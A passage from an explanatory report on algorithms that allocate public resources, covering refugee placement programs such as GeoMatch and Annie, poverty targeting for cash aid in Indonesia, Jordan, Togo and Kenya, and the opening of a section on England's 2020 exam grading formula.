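The best-known gains from these programs come from counterfactual simulations, which rerun past cases under a different rule. Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues took 919 refugees who had arrived in the United States in the third quarter of 2016 and reassigned them by computer. Predicted employment after 90 days rose from 34% to 48%, a relative gain of 41%. For 888 people who had arrived in Switzerland in 2013, predicted employment at the end of the third calendar year rose from 15% to 26%, a relative gain of 73%. Trapp and colleagues estimated gains of 22% to 38% for Annie.

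Nobody can observe how a refugee would have done in another town, so the researchers relied on the models' own predictions. This can cause a bias called the winner's curse. Suppose a person's true chance of work is 30% in each of ten towns, but errors in the model produce estimates from 22% to 38%. The program picks the town estimated at 38%. If researchers use the same estimate to judge the result, they will report a gain of eight percentage points that does not exist.

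*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) tested how large the error could be, using artificial data that resembled the American records except that no assignment could do better than chance. The 2018 method still reported a gain of about 60%. The paper also showed that accurate models, randomly assigned past cases, and separate training and test data do not prevent the problem, even in combination.

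The developers answered with new estimates in Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. One of their methods uses only refugees whom the agency happened to send where the program would have sent them, and gives more weight to those who were unlikely to be sent there. It therefore relies on real outcomes, not predictions. For the original American assignments, the new methods estimated gains of about 10 to 14 percentage points, close to the 13 points from the old method. But the estimates were imprecise. The one based on real outcomes alone had a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 28.8 points. The reply makes it unlikely that the American gain was an illusion, but leaves its size very uncertain.

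### What happened in Switzerland

A field trial avoids this problem, and *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports the first one. Between January 2020 and June 2023, the Swiss State Secretariat for Migration randomly divided refugee cases, each a family or a single person, into two groups. Half received a canton recommended by GeoMatch and half a canton drawn at random, which is close to the usual Swiss procedure. The groups had separate but identical quotas, so any advantage for the GeoMatch group could not come from taking places in the best cantons away from the other group. Neither the refugees nor the placement officers knew which method had produced a recommendation.

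The table shows the results for the first 2,000 cases.

| Outcome | Random canton | Effect of GeoMatch, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of months in work over three years | 22.3% | +2.2 | 0.05 to 4.3 |
| At least one adult in work after 36 months | 47.7% | +5.2 | 1.1 to 9.3 |
| At least one adult held a job for six months or more | 40.2% | +5.6 | 1.5 to 9.6 |
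| At least one adult had an open-ended contract | 34.7% | +4.5 | 0.5 to 8.4 |
| At least one adult worked at any time in three years | 60.9% | +2.3 | −1.6 to 6.1 |

The program was maximising the first outcome, which the researchers had named in advance as their main test. They had also planned to report the last outcome, but added the other three later. The gain is modest but valuable for a program that costs little to run, and the researchers compare it with the effect of hundreds of hours of language teaching. Their estimate that the government gains 27 francs for each franc spent is less secure, because it leaves out development costs and rests on an effect per adult whose confidence interval just includes zero.

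The 2018 simulation predicted a gain of 11 percentage points in employment in the third year. The closest figure from the trial, for individual adults after 36 months, is 4.6 points, a little under half of that. The program's task was harder in the trial, partly because it had to place people as they arrived. The Swiss authorities also required it to spread the main nationalities evenly across cantons, so it could not send more people of one nationality to the cantons where that nationality did well.

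The results also varied with when people were placed. The researchers found no clear effect for those placed in 2020 and 2021, but for those placed in 2022 and 2023, the share of months in work rose by 3.9 percentage points. They had not planned this comparison, but the pandemic is a plausible explanation. The models were trained on data from a time when hotels and restaurants were hiring, and many refugees in Switzerland work in them.

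GeoMatch's developers ran the trial themselves, though the blinding and the use of official employment records left little room for bias. A bigger limitation is that the 2,000 cases included only 2,156 adults, 84% of them men, so the trial provides little evidence about how to combine a couple's chances of finding work.

The results also cast doubt on how much protection human review provides. Officers could override any recommendation, but they followed 96.5% of GeoMatch's recommendations and 97.3% of the random ones. When they overrode one, it was often because of family ties or medical needs. This is a useful check on unsuitable placements, but the officers were evidently not judging where each person would find work.

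### What the Dutch version counts as success

The Central Agency for the Reception of Asylum Seekers (COA) began a GeoMatch project in 2021 to help place refugees in the 35 Dutch labour market regions. COA aimed to raise employment in the first year by four percentage points. For *GeoMatch/MisMatch* (2026), Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues studied 35 documents that they and journalists from Follow the Money obtained through freedom of information requests. The documents include the developers' technical description, COA's project plan and an audit by the consultancy Deloitte.

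COA's plan says the program will match refugees' skills, qualifications and preferences with the needs of regional employers. According to the technical description, the target variable is whether a person found "any employment in any of the 12 months" after moving into local housing. One day of work therefore counts the same as a year. The program estimates the chance that at least one family member will meet this standard. A region where a family has a 60% chance of a few weeks' harvest work would score higher than one where it has a 50% chance of a permanent job.

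The developers can defend measuring employment early. In the 2018 Swiss data, refugees who had a job at the end of their first calendar year were 43 percentage points more likely to have one at the end of their third. An early measure also lets the developers update the models sooner when the economy changes, which would have helped in the pandemic. But both arguments concern people who are in work at the end of the first year, and neither justifies counting a single day's work in March.

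The Swiss trial suggests that it matters how employment is measured. GeoMatch clearly increased the share of cases in which somebody held a job for at least six months, but its effect on whether anybody ever worked was too small to distinguish from zero. An agency that used only the second measure could have concluded that the program did not work. According to Alajak and colleagues, Statistics Netherlands already defines employment more strictly, as working at least 12 hours a week for six months.

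### Leaving out the people who left

The developers excluded from the Dutch data any refugees who had moved on to a second or third region, because nobody could tell which region had helped them find a later job. This is a real difficulty, but the exclusion removes many people. About 20% of refugees in the Netherlands move again, according to an earlier Dutch study that Alajak and colleagues cite.

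Suppose that 100 refugees go to a region where 40 find work and 60 do not, and that 30 of those without work then leave. Among the 70 who stay, 57% have jobs, so the region looks much better than it would if all 100 were counted. It could instead look worse if the people who leave are mainly those with job offers elsewhere. The models still predict employment, but only for the kind of people who stayed, so Alajak and colleagues go too far when they say that the program learns to send people where they are likely to stay instead of where they will succeed.

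One way to keep these refugees in the data is to record their outcomes under the region where the agency first placed them. The question is then whether sending somebody to a region leads to a job anywhere, which is arguably what the agency needs to know. The main analysis of the Swiss trial did this, although few people there moved, partly because the law restricts moves between cantons.

### What the total leaves out

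None of the versions described here measures job quality. The Swiss measure rewards longer employment, but the migration register does not record wages, so a refugee doctor who cleans hotel rooms for three years gets the highest possible score. By contrast, the Dutch Social and Economic Council wants municipalities to have a legal duty to help refugees find work that matches their skills (Darroch, 2026, *Support for refugees should prioritise finding skilled work*).

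Annie's developers had little choice but to use employment 90 days after arrival as their measure. It was the only outcome that American agencies recorded systematically, and the government assesses the agencies on it. Trapp and colleagues say they would have liked to include other outcomes, such as health, housing and education. The available records also shaped the five-year limit in the liver score.

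Some towns lack interpreters for certain languages or support for single parents. In simulations where the program ignored these needs, it sent about a quarter of refugees to towns that could not meet them, compared with about 12% of cases under the staff's own placements. Adding the needs as constraints solved this with little loss of predicted employment. The unconstrained program also sent many single people to three towns with good job prospects and larger families to the others. The researchers thought an agency might reject this as unfair. When they required a minimum average family size in each town, the gain fell from over 30% but usually stayed well above 20%.

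Friends, wider family and community are harder to include. Before GeoMatch, COA staff interviewed each refugee, noted any close relatives, medical advice, extended family and connections to a region, and then recommended a region. Staff still hold the interview, but they now receive three suggestions from the program before making up to three of their own. A different official chooses from the combined list. Ties to an aunt or a church can therefore still influence the decision through the staff's suggestions, but the score does not include them.

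Official policy in Switzerland disperses refugees of each nationality across the cantons, which works against ties between people from the same country. Earlier Swiss research found that sending a refugee to a canton with 10% more people from the same country raised the chance of employment after three years by about 0.3 points. The government gives up some employment to share responsibility evenly among cantons, and it openly states this value as a constraint.

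Refugees' own wishes have little influence on where they are placed in either country. Swiss officials consider preferences only in narrow cases, such as close family or health needs, as they did before GeoMatch. A Stanford ethics board waived consent for the trial because the trial was part of routine placement and used administrative records. COA tells refugees on its website that a computer system estimates their chances of work in each region, but gives little information there about how the decision works or whether they can opt out.

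A refugee who asks for a reason may not get much of an answer. COA and the developers agreed not to show staff the charts of which facts most influenced the predictions, reasoning that individual predictions would give "an incomplete picture" of COA's aims. The charts would not have helped Amina much, because they describe whole regions rather than individuals. She would need to know her estimated chance in each town and how far the needs of other refugees had counted against her. Annie shows staff something close to this. Its screen displays the employment score for each town and uses colour to show the score after a deduction for other refugees' need for the place. Staff would still have to justify the decision to Amina.

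### How far the documents support the critics

Alajak and colleagues conclude that the Dutch program reproduces inequality, risks discrimination and should be reconsidered. The documents support their account of the target variable, the excluded movers and the limited information given to staff. They also support the criticism that the program uses no information about current demand for workers and relies entirely on how earlier refugees did. The Swiss results from 2020 and 2021 suggest how badly relying on past results can work when the economy changes.

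Alajak and colleagues also infer from the variable-importance plots in the technical description that the program does not match people by their skills in any meaningful way. For each region, a plot ranks the facts about refugees by how much they improved the model's predictions. Age, date of assignment, country of origin, sex and marital status ranked high, while work experience in particular industries ranked low, even experience in computing in regions known for technology.

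The plots cannot establish this, because they show what helps to predict who finds work within a region, whereas placement depends on differences between regions. If people under 30 were 20 percentage points more likely to find work in every region, age would come near the top of all 35 plots but would not change which region is best for anyone. Experience in computing could rank near the bottom because few refugees have it, and still determine where a programmer should go.

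Related characteristics can also share or take over each other's importance scores. Trapp and colleagues therefore warn that such scores "should not be taken as direct measures of feature relevance". The plots also don't show whether a characteristic raises or lowers the predicted chance of finding work. Alajak and colleagues read the high rank of "male", and the absence of "female", as evidence that the model links being a man with finding work. This may well be true, but the plot would look the same if the model linked being a man with not finding work, and "female" could be absent because one yes-or-no column is enough to record both sexes. A better test would remove a characteristic, run the program again and count how many recommendations change. Alajak and colleagues suggest something similar for future research.

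The plots do show that the Dutch models use sex, nationality and marital status. This raises a legal and moral question even if everybody's chances improve, because a man and a woman with the same qualifications could receive different recommendations. The question is harder to avoid in the Swiss trial because the authorities' register had no data on education, occupation, work history or command of the local language. The program relied instead on facts such as age, sex, nationality, native language and marital status, so its gains came largely from the kind of information the critics object to.

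According to the Dutch documents, the developers projected that the program would save 5.3 million euros a year through lower benefit payments and higher tax revenue, or 4.5 million without sensitive predictors such as religion and ethnicity. The program would keep 85% of the projected savings without those predictors, which suggests that COA could give them up fairly cheaply. Alajak and colleagues argue instead that the difference makes ethnic profiling central to the program's business case. The lower projection probably still relies on some ethnic information, because country of origin and language can stand in for ethnicity. COA has not released the final list of variables, so outsiders cannot tell which ones the program uses.

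The critics also expect refugees with poor prospects to end up in regions where earlier refugees struggled. This could happen, but maximising the total does not require it. In the example above, Omar has the lower chance of work in both towns but still gets the better town because he has more to gain from it. Evidence from Switzerland is mildly reassuring. Among cases placed there in 2022 and 2023, 34.4% of those in the GeoMatch group had no work in three years, compared with 39.0% of the others. We cannot tell from these figures whether particular people were worse off, and conditions in the Netherlands may differ. COA could settle much of the argument by publishing the predicted chances that different groups receive under the program and under its staff's own recommendations.

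### Letting refugees choose

The 2018 article suggested that a program could maximise a weighted average of predicted employment and refugees' preferences, if someone collected those preferences. In an interview published by the Immigration Policy Lab, Jens Hainmueller and Kirk Bansak describe a version the developers designed later. The government first sets a minimum level of employment, such as 25%, and the algorithm then places refugees according to their preferences as long as the assignment reaches that level.

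In the example of Amina and Omar, the average chance of work is 0.40 if Amina goes to Northtown and 0.525 if Omar does. If the government requires an average of at least 0.35, either assignment is acceptable, and the choice can depend on what Amina and Omar prefer. If it requires at least 0.50, Omar must go to Northtown whatever Amina wants. Setting a minimum makes employment a constraint rather than the objective, and the government has to say openly how much choice it will give up for more jobs.

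Hainmueller and Bansak say that in this version nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, and no exchange of places afterwards could help one person without making another worse off. They also give practical reasons for asking refugees where they want to live. The records do not show whether a refugee has a friend who can offer a job, or is gay and wants to live near a supportive community. People sent where they do not want to live are also likely to leave, so the refugees missing from the Dutch data may include many whose preferences the agency most needed to know.

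Asking refugees where they want to live also raises practical difficulties. It costs money, refugees may know little about the places on offer, and some may wrongly expect to get their first choice. Trapp and colleagues add that people who distrust the authorities may not feel safe answering honestly. Governments also worry that towns would demand, in return, to choose which refugees they receive.

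A German project, Re:Match, tried a preference-based system with 137 people who had fled Ukraine and moved to eight municipalities in 2023 and 2024. According to the Berlin Governance Platform's *Re:MatchJob* page, trained staff who had themselves been displaced interviewed each participant about their needs and wishes, while the municipalities described their housing, services and labour markets. The organisers had developed the criteria in workshops with displaced Ukrainians and the participating cities. The algorithm first ruled out unsuitable places, such as those without accessible housing for someone who needed it, and then scored the rest.

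Re:Match also optimises across the whole group, so some participants may not get their first choice. But the score includes what people asked for, and each participant receives a personal explanation of the match and can refuse the match. The right to refuse comes from the European rules on temporary protection for Ukrainians, and the organisers accept that other groups might not have it.

The organisers report that participants learned German faster than average, formed strong social ties and wanted to stay. These results cannot show that the matching was responsible, because the project involved so few people and only eight municipalities, all of them willing, and had no randomised comparison. Participants wanted more help finding work, including language courses, childcare and recognition of their qualifications. Most had named work as one of their main concerns in the matching, and the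 follow-up project, Re:MatchJob, has focused on work since March 2025.

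## Cash aid: predicting who is poor

Agencies that place refugees can check later who found work, but cash programmes in poor countries usually have no official record of how much people have to live on, because most people farm for themselves or work informally. Many programmes therefore predict each household's spending from things a visitor can see, such as what its walls are made of or whether it has a motorbike, and pay the households with the lowest predicted spending. In a trial in 640 Indonesian villages, this method left out about half of the poor. When villagers chose the recipients themselves, they did slightly worse by the government's definition of poverty, but they seem to have had a different idea of who is poor, and their choices led to far fewer complaints.

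### How a proxy means test works

A means test pays people whose income is below a limit. A proxy means test uses a prediction instead. Analysts start with a survey that recorded both what households spent and what they owned. They then fit a regression, a formula that gives each trait the weight that brings the predictions closest to the recorded spending. After that, officials need to collect only the traits from everyone else:

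ŷᵢ = β₀ + β₁x₁ᵢ + β₂x₂ᵢ + … + βₖxₖᵢ

Here ŷᵢ is the predicted spending per person in household i, the x's are the household's traits and the β's are the weights on those traits. The programme either pays every household whose ŷᵢ is below a cut-off, or pays households in order of ŷᵢ, lowest first, until the money runs out.

Suppose the poverty line and the cut-off are both 2 dollars a day, and the regression produces this formula:

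predicted spending = 1.60 + 0.50 (if brick walls) + 0.70 (if a motorbike) − 0.10 × number of children

| Household | Brick walls | Motorbike | Children | Predicted | Actual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ani | No | No | 3 | 1.30 | 1.20 | Paid, correctly |
| Budi | Yes | Yes | 2 | 2.60 | 1.40 | Exclusion error |
| Citra | No | No | 1 | 1.50 | 2.50 | Inclusion error |
| Dewi | Yes | No | 0 | 2.10 | 2.30 | Not paid, correctly |
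| Farah | No | Yes | 0 | 2.30 | 2.20 | Not paid, correctly |
| Eko | Yes | Yes | 1 | 2.70 | 3.10 | Not paid, correctly |

Budi built his house and bought the motorbike before he fell ill and stopped working. Citra has just found a good job and has not yet bought anything. The formula is based on what people already own, so it tends to miss recent gains and losses of income.

An exclusion error leaves out a household that the programme should serve, and an inclusion error pays one that it should not. In this example the exclusion error rate is 50%, because the test misses one of the two poor households. The test also pays one household that is not poor, so the inclusion error rate is 25% as a share of the four households that are not poor, or 50% as a share of the two recipients. Raising the cut-off to 2.65 dollars would bring in Budi, but also Dewi and Farah, who are not poor.

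Weak predictions also make poor households look less poor than they are. The share of the variation in spending that a regression explains is called R². In an ordinary regression, a household that spends a dollar less than average has a prediction that is, on average, only R² dollars below average. The formulas in the Indonesian trial had an average R² of 0.48, so the poorest households looked only about half as far below average as they really were. A fixed cut-off would therefore exclude many of them. Paying a fixed number of households, starting with the lowest prediction, avoids that problem, but some households are still ranked wrongly because the formula doesn't explain all of the variation in spending.

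### Letting villagers choose

Indonesia's national cash programme paid about 19 million households during economic crises. The World Bank estimated that 45% of the money in 2005 and 2006 went to households that were not poor, and that 47% of the poor received nothing. People protested about the lists of recipients, and more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part.

In *Targeting the Poor* (2012), Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues worked with the government to compare three ways of choosing recipients. They randomly assigned one method to each of 640 neighbourhoods, which averaged 54 households. They fixed the number of recipients in advance, at about 30% of households. Each recipient got a single payment of about 3 dollars, a little more than a labourer's daily wage.

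- **Proxy means test (209 villages).** Officials went door to door recording 49 traits and selected the households with the lowest predicted spending.
- **Villagers' ranking (214 villages).** At a public meeting, a facilitator hung up a string to represent the range from poorest to best-off. Villagers compared households two at a time and placed a card for each one along the string.
- **Hybrid (217 villages).** Villagers held the same meeting, and officials then applied the proxy means test to the households ranked poorest.

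The error rates come from a separate survey, done shortly beforehand, that measured actual spending in a sample of about nine households per village. The researchers counted a household as poor if it spent less than about 2 dollars per person a day, adjusted for local prices. For the second and third methods below, each rate is the proxy means test's rate plus the method's estimated difference from it.

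| Error | Proxy means test | Villagers | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All households wrongly paid or left out | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Poor households left out | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Very poor households left out | 48% | 47% | 47% |
| Other households paid | 18% | 23% | 22% |

The villagers' extra errors were mostly payments to households just above the poverty line. The differences in the share of poor households left out could be due to chance. The researchers also simulated monthly payments of about 10 dollars, as in the national programme. These would have cut the poverty rate from 33.9% to 31.5% under the proxy means test and to 32.0% under the villagers' ranking. The difference between the two methods' results could also be due to chance.

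This comparison somewhat understates what the test can do. Unlike villagers' rankings, the test's scores can be compared across villages, so they could be used to shift money from richer villages to poorer ones. Each village had a fixed number of recipients, which ruled this out. Without that limit, the test's advantage would have been about 6 percentage points instead of 3.

People were much happier with the villagers' choices. Complaint boxes contained an average of 1.7 complaints per village after the proxy means test and 0.6 after the villagers' ranking. Only 57% of village heads thought the test was an appropriate method, compared with 94% for the ranking. When surveyors in one province showed people the list of recipients, those in test villages wanted to add 1.5 households and remove 1.0 on average. Those in villages that had done their own ranking wanted to add 0.9 and remove 0.4.

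People did not have to attend the meeting to be satisfied. In half of the villages that held one, only a few local leaders took part, and satisfaction there was about the same. Residents may have liked the resulting list better, or they may have cared that somebody local had drawn it up.

The hybrid had the disadvantages of both methods. It made about as many errors as the villagers, and households liked it hardly any better than the test. Officials who invite people to decide and then use a formula to overrule them may lose much of the goodwill the meeting created.

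### What villagers counted as poverty

Before the experiment, surveyors asked several households in each village to rank one another privately from poorest to richest. These private rankings had a correlation of 0.51 with the proxy means test's ranking and 0.75 with the public meeting's. The meeting's ranking also matched households' views of their own poverty more closely than the test's did, but it was less correlated with actual spending (0.39, compared with 0.45 for the test).

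Villagers' private rankings of their neighbours contained information about spending that the 49 traits did not, so villagers evidently knew things that the formula missed. Tiredness explains part of the gap. The meetings lasted 1.7 hours on average, and villagers seemed to judge the first households at least as accurately as the test did, but later ones less accurately. Alatas and colleagues conclude that the main reason was villagers' different idea of poverty, though they cannot completely rule out that villagers lacked information about what their neighbours spent.

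The researchers compared households with the same spending per person to find out what that idea was. People at the meetings placed widows about 11 percentage points lower in the ranking than otherwise similar households. They placed relatives of village leaders about 5 points higher, perhaps because these relatives can get help in an emergency. They also ranked large families as better off than their spending per person suggested, presumably because people who live together share costs. In the private rankings, neighbours also treated illness, disability and a lack of schooling as signs of poverty, but the meeting rankings did not clearly show this for illness or disability.

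These judgements concern how well a household can earn and how badly a setback would hurt it. Two families can spend the same amount this month even though one is much closer to disaster. Adding more traits to the formula would not capture this, because a regression weights each trait only by how well it predicts spending. The villagers gave widows priority over other households with the same spending. The Indonesian formula did not, even though it included the sex and marital status of the head of the household.

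### Jordan's Takaful programme

Jordan's Takaful programme shows how such a ranking can look to the people it leaves out. Takaful began in 2019 with World Bank support and pays families roughly 56 to 192 dollars a month, according to CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University. The National Aid Fund, the government agency in charge, first screens out families that do not meet basic conditions. An algorithm then ranks the rest from poorest to richest using 57 indicators (Digital Watch, *Poverty targeting algorithms expose flawed World Bank cash transfer program in Jordan*). The indicators include household size and whether a family owns a car, livestock or a business (Toh and Braunschweiger, 2023, *Jordan*).

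Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) concluded that the programme was leaving out people in hardship. AP (2023) reported that those left out included owners of modest businesses, and quoted a Human Rights Watch researcher who blamed the algorithm's "rigid model of what poverty should look like". Owning a business may predict spending fairly well across the country, but it works badly as an indicator for a shopkeeper whose shop is losing money, because the shop still counts as a sign of wealth.

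The National Aid Fund says the algorithm estimates income and wealth so that the money goes to the poorest families. The World Bank has acknowledged that programmes aimed at the poor are prone to error and often fail to reach them, according to the AI Incident Database's summary of the Human Rights Watch report. The Bank maintains that new technology can make selection more accurate, reliable and efficient.

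Better data might well help the shopkeeper, whose low income the algorithm fails to detect, but would not help people like the Indonesian widows, who spend no less than their neighbours. The Bank's position therefore addresses complaints about inaccurate predictions but not the complaint that the programme defines poverty too narrowly.

Human Rights Watch relied on interviews with applicants, recipients, officials and activists, and on World Bank documents. This evidence can show that particular families went without help and why, but not what share of poor Jordanians the programme misses or whether another method would miss fewer. The Indonesian results suggest that such cases are probably common, since a carefully built formula there missed half of the poor. Human Rights Watch (2023) called on Jordan and the Bank to stop choosing recipients purely by income and socio-economic status and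 to move towards social protection for everyone.

### Togo's phone records

When Covid-19 reached Togo in 2020, the government had no list of households it could use for a proxy means test, and no time to make one. In April it launched Novissi, a cash programme that sent money to people's phones. Novissi first paid informal workers around the capital, whom the government identified from the electoral register. The government and the charity GiveDirectly then extended the programme to the poorest people in the 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest administrative districts.

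In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe how they helped choose the recipients. They first used satellite images to estimate which cantons were poorest. They then surveyed 8,915 phone subscribers, matched each person's answers to records of their phone use, and trained a model to predict poverty from those records. They could then use the model to score subscribers who had not been surveyed. The budget covered 29% of people in the chosen cantons, so the researchers measured how many of the poorest 29% each method would leave out.

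| Method | Exclusion error, rural programme | Exclusion error, simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| People who spent least on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers, as in the original programme | 78% | 76% |
| People in the poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
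| Random selection | 70% | 71% |
| Proxy means test | No data | 37% |

In the rural programme, phone records clearly worked better than the other methods available at the time, but they still missed 53% of the poorest people. Each method selected as many people as there were in the poorest group, so 53% of the recipients chosen from phone records would also have come from outside that group. The original rule found fewer of the poorest than a lottery would have, but it was meant to help people who lost work because of the lockdown.

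The figures for the rural programme share a weakness with the care-management case, where an accuracy test relied on the very proxy being questioned. A phone interview was too short to measure spending, so the researchers defined the poorest people by a proxy means test, which explained only 48% of the variation in spending. The rural error rates therefore show how well one prediction matched another. The national simulation used actual spending and gave a similar figure for phone records. A proxy means test did much better in that simulation, but the researchers had fitted it to recent data, and such tests become less accurate over time.

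Models that predict poverty from phone records also go out of date. When the model or the records were about 18 months old, the share of recipients who were actually poor fell by 10% to 14%. That loss was nearly as large as the models' advantage over choosing whole districts.

The algorithm was only one of several obstacles. Applicants needed a voter card, a SIM card and enough literacy to register by phone, which took four attempts on average. About 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of those succeeded. If these rates also held for the poorest, and the algorithm then selected 47% of those who had registered, only about 14% of the poorest people would have received money. This figure is rough because the obstacles overlap.

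The researchers checked whether the model wrongly excluded women or particular ethnic groups more often than others, and found no large differences. But the check covered only households whose phone records they could match to a survey. In rural areas, 33% of women and 71% of men owned a phone, so requiring one may have affected women more than the model did. Refused applicants would also have found the decision hard to contest, because the score depends in a complicated way on how a person uses their phone, whereas people at the Indonesian meetings could watch the cards being put up.

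### The poorest, or those who gain most

The error rates from Indonesia and Togo measure performance against the goal of finding the poorest people. A cash programme could instead aim to do as much good as possible with its money, which requires knowing how much each household would gain. The poorest household may not be the one that would gain most, just as the patient at greatest risk in the earlier example was not the one the nurse's visits would help most.

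Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues examined the question in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (2022), using a large trial in rural Kenya. GiveDirectly offered 1,000 dollars, about three-quarters of a year's spending, to households with thatched roofs in randomly chosen villages. The researchers had data on 4,749 thatched-roof households, some in villages that received the money and some in villages that did not. From 16 ordinary traits, they predicted what each household would spend without the transfer and how much the transfer would increase that spending. They then compared the half of households predicted to be poorest with the half predicted to gain most.

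Adjusted for local prices, the transfer raised household spending by about 247 dollars in the poorest half and 405 dollars in the half that gained most. Only 26% of the poorest half were also in the half that gained most. A programme that paid only the poorest half would therefore have raised spending much less than one that paid only the half that gained most.

Household size explains much of this. Each household received the same amount, but the poorest had three members on average and those that gained most had six. The gain per person was about 83 dollars in the poorest half and 67 dollars in the households that gained most. Paying large households still helps more people per transfer, but a programme that adjusted its payments for household size might face a different choice. The evidence of a difference between the groups was also weaker for other outcomes. The differences in assets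 and food spending were too uncertain to rule out zero, and the two groups gained about equally on an index of food security.

Whom to pay then depends on how much more a dollar matters to a poorer person. The researchers represent this with a welfare function:

W(y) = (1 − e^(−αy)) / α

Here y is a person's spending and α is how strongly helping the poor is preferred. When α is zero, a dollar counts the same whoever gets it. Suppose Grace lives on 400 dollars a year and would gain 100 from a transfer, while Mary lives on 900 and would gain 200. The value of paying either of them is W after the transfer minus W before it.

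| α | Value of paying Grace | Value of paying Mary | Who should receive the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | Mary |
| 0.001 | 64 | 74 | Mary |
| 0.002 | 41 | 27 | Grace |

A laboratory study in Nairobi estimated α at about 0.001 from people's choices between gambles. At that value, the best policy in the Kenyan data would pay 54% of the poorest half and 68% of the half that gained most. The best policy would pay 91% of the poorest half if α were 0.0075, and 96% if it were 0.015.

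The published version of *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) concludes that choosing by poverty alone is unattractive unless the planner is "extremely redistributive". When α is 0.001, the planner values an extra dollar for somebody living on 400 dollars about 11% more than one for somebody living on 500. At 0.0075 the planner values it about twice as much, and at 0.015 about four and a half times as much. Most people would probably find the last figure extreme, but they may disagree about the middle one.

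The 2022 working paper reported a much stronger result. At an α of 0.015, 64% of the people the planner should pay were outside the poorest half, compared with 4% in the published version. The two goals still conflict, but a strong preference for the poor now leads to nearly the same choices as the usual policy.

An algorithm that maximised extra spending would also tend to move widows down the queue for help, whereas the Indonesian villagers moved them up. Widows lived in 36% of the poorest households but only 12% of those that gained most. Haushofer and colleagues warn that their approach could deepen inequality, because people who face discrimination may be less able to turn cash into lasting gains. They suggest that these groups may need longer support or another kind of help.

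Predicting gains is also harder than predicting poverty, because nobody can observe the same household both with and without the transfer. An ordinary regression, of the kind common in proxy means tests, predicted more than twice the gain that the chosen households actually had. The same winner's curse affected the refugee simulations.

### The case for a formula

The best argument for choosing recipients is that there is too little money for everyone. Aiken and colleagues considered a budget of 4 million dollars for 154,238 people who had registered for Novissi. Equal shares would give each person about 26 dollars, while paying only 29% of the registrants would give each recipient about 89 dollars. In their simulations, every method of choosing the poor did more good than equal shares, provided the number of recipients was well chosen. Human Rights Watch's proposal therefore makes most sense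 if governments and donors are willing to spend more.

A proxy means test is also much cheaper than measuring what people spend. Togo's national survey took about three hours per household and covered more than 200 items. But other methods can cost even less. In Indonesia, the test cost 146 dollars per village and the villagers' meeting 65 dollars, or 153 and 110 dollars when the value of the villagers' time is included. A later trial in about 600 villages also tested self-targeting, in which people have to apply. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues report in *Targeting the poor* that self-targeting found poorer recipients than the proxy means test did, at a lower administrative cost.

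Supporters of formulas also fear that local leaders will favour their friends and relatives. To test this, the 2012 trial limited half of the meetings to leaders, and those villages had no more errors than the others. Leaders and their relatives were about 7 percentage points less likely to receive money under the villagers' ranking than under the proxy means test. This is good evidence against favouritism, but only for a single payment of 3 dollars. Leaders would have much more to gain from controlling a monthly payment that lasted for years. People have also learned to manipulate some proxy means tests, so using a formula does not remove the temptation to cheat.

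### How the World Food Programme chooses

The shortage of aid has become much worse. The number of people facing acute food insecurity in countries where the United Nations World Food Programme (WFP) works rose from 135 million in 2019 to over 319 million in 2025 (WFP, 2026). In 2025, unprecedented funding cuts forced the agency to be stricter about whom it helps, where and for how long.

WFP separates targeting from prioritization. Targeting means selecting communities, households or individuals based on a programme's objectives and assessments of need, with the communities' participation. Prioritization means deciding who in that group receives help when there is not enough for everyone. These definitions come from GPPi (2026), a research institute that WFP commissioned to evaluate its methods between January 2019 and May 2025. No single formula applies everywhere, and country offices adapt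 their approach to local conditions.

The evaluation found most of these choices appropriate, given the pressures on the agency. WFP's rules were largely adequate, but they were scattered across documents, and offices received little strategic direction on how to prioritise under pressure. According to a WFP infographic, selecting people by vulnerability made the distribution fairer but raised costs. Country offices wanted clearer guidance on that trade-off, which they would have trouble judging themselves because WFP does not track what targeting costs.

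WFP also rarely documents or communicates the reasons for its approach, according to slides it prepared for its executive board in February 2026. A family that loses its rations may therefore never learn why, even if the decision involved no algorithm. The evaluators recommended that WFP enforce minimum standards and help country offices adopt more transparent and cost-effective methods. But the funding cuts have reduced the technical staff who could do this work.

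## Exam grades in England in 2020: keeping the national distribution steady

In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, had to estimate the results of exams that nobody had sat. It used a formula that kept each school's results close to those of earlier years. National results stayed fairly steady, as the government had asked, but the formula lowered 39% of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. An excellent pupil could miss the top grade because their school had a weak record. The government abandoned the formula four days after A-level results day.

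### What the government asked for

Pupils in England usually take GCSE exams at 16 and A levels at 18. A-level grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail, and universities often offer places on condition that a pupil gets certain grades. On 18 March 2020 the education secretary cancelled that summer's exams because of Covid-19. About 275,000 A-level pupils and 951,000 GCSE pupils still needed grades to move on to university, further study or work.

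On 31 March, the education secretary instructed Ofqual to maintain standards as far as possible and to ensure that the distribution of grades "follows a similar profile to that in previous years" (Ofqual, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, 2020). This was sensible because universities and employers compare applicants from different years, so a sudden rise in grades in 2020 would have put pupils from 2019 and 2021 at a disadvantage.

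Ofqual then set five aims of its own. The first was to give pupils the grades they would most likely have achieved in the exams. The others were to treat schools and subjects alike, to avoid disadvantaging any group, to use a method that exam boards could carry out on time and, where possible, to make it easy to explain. In a public consultation, 89% of respondents supported these aims.

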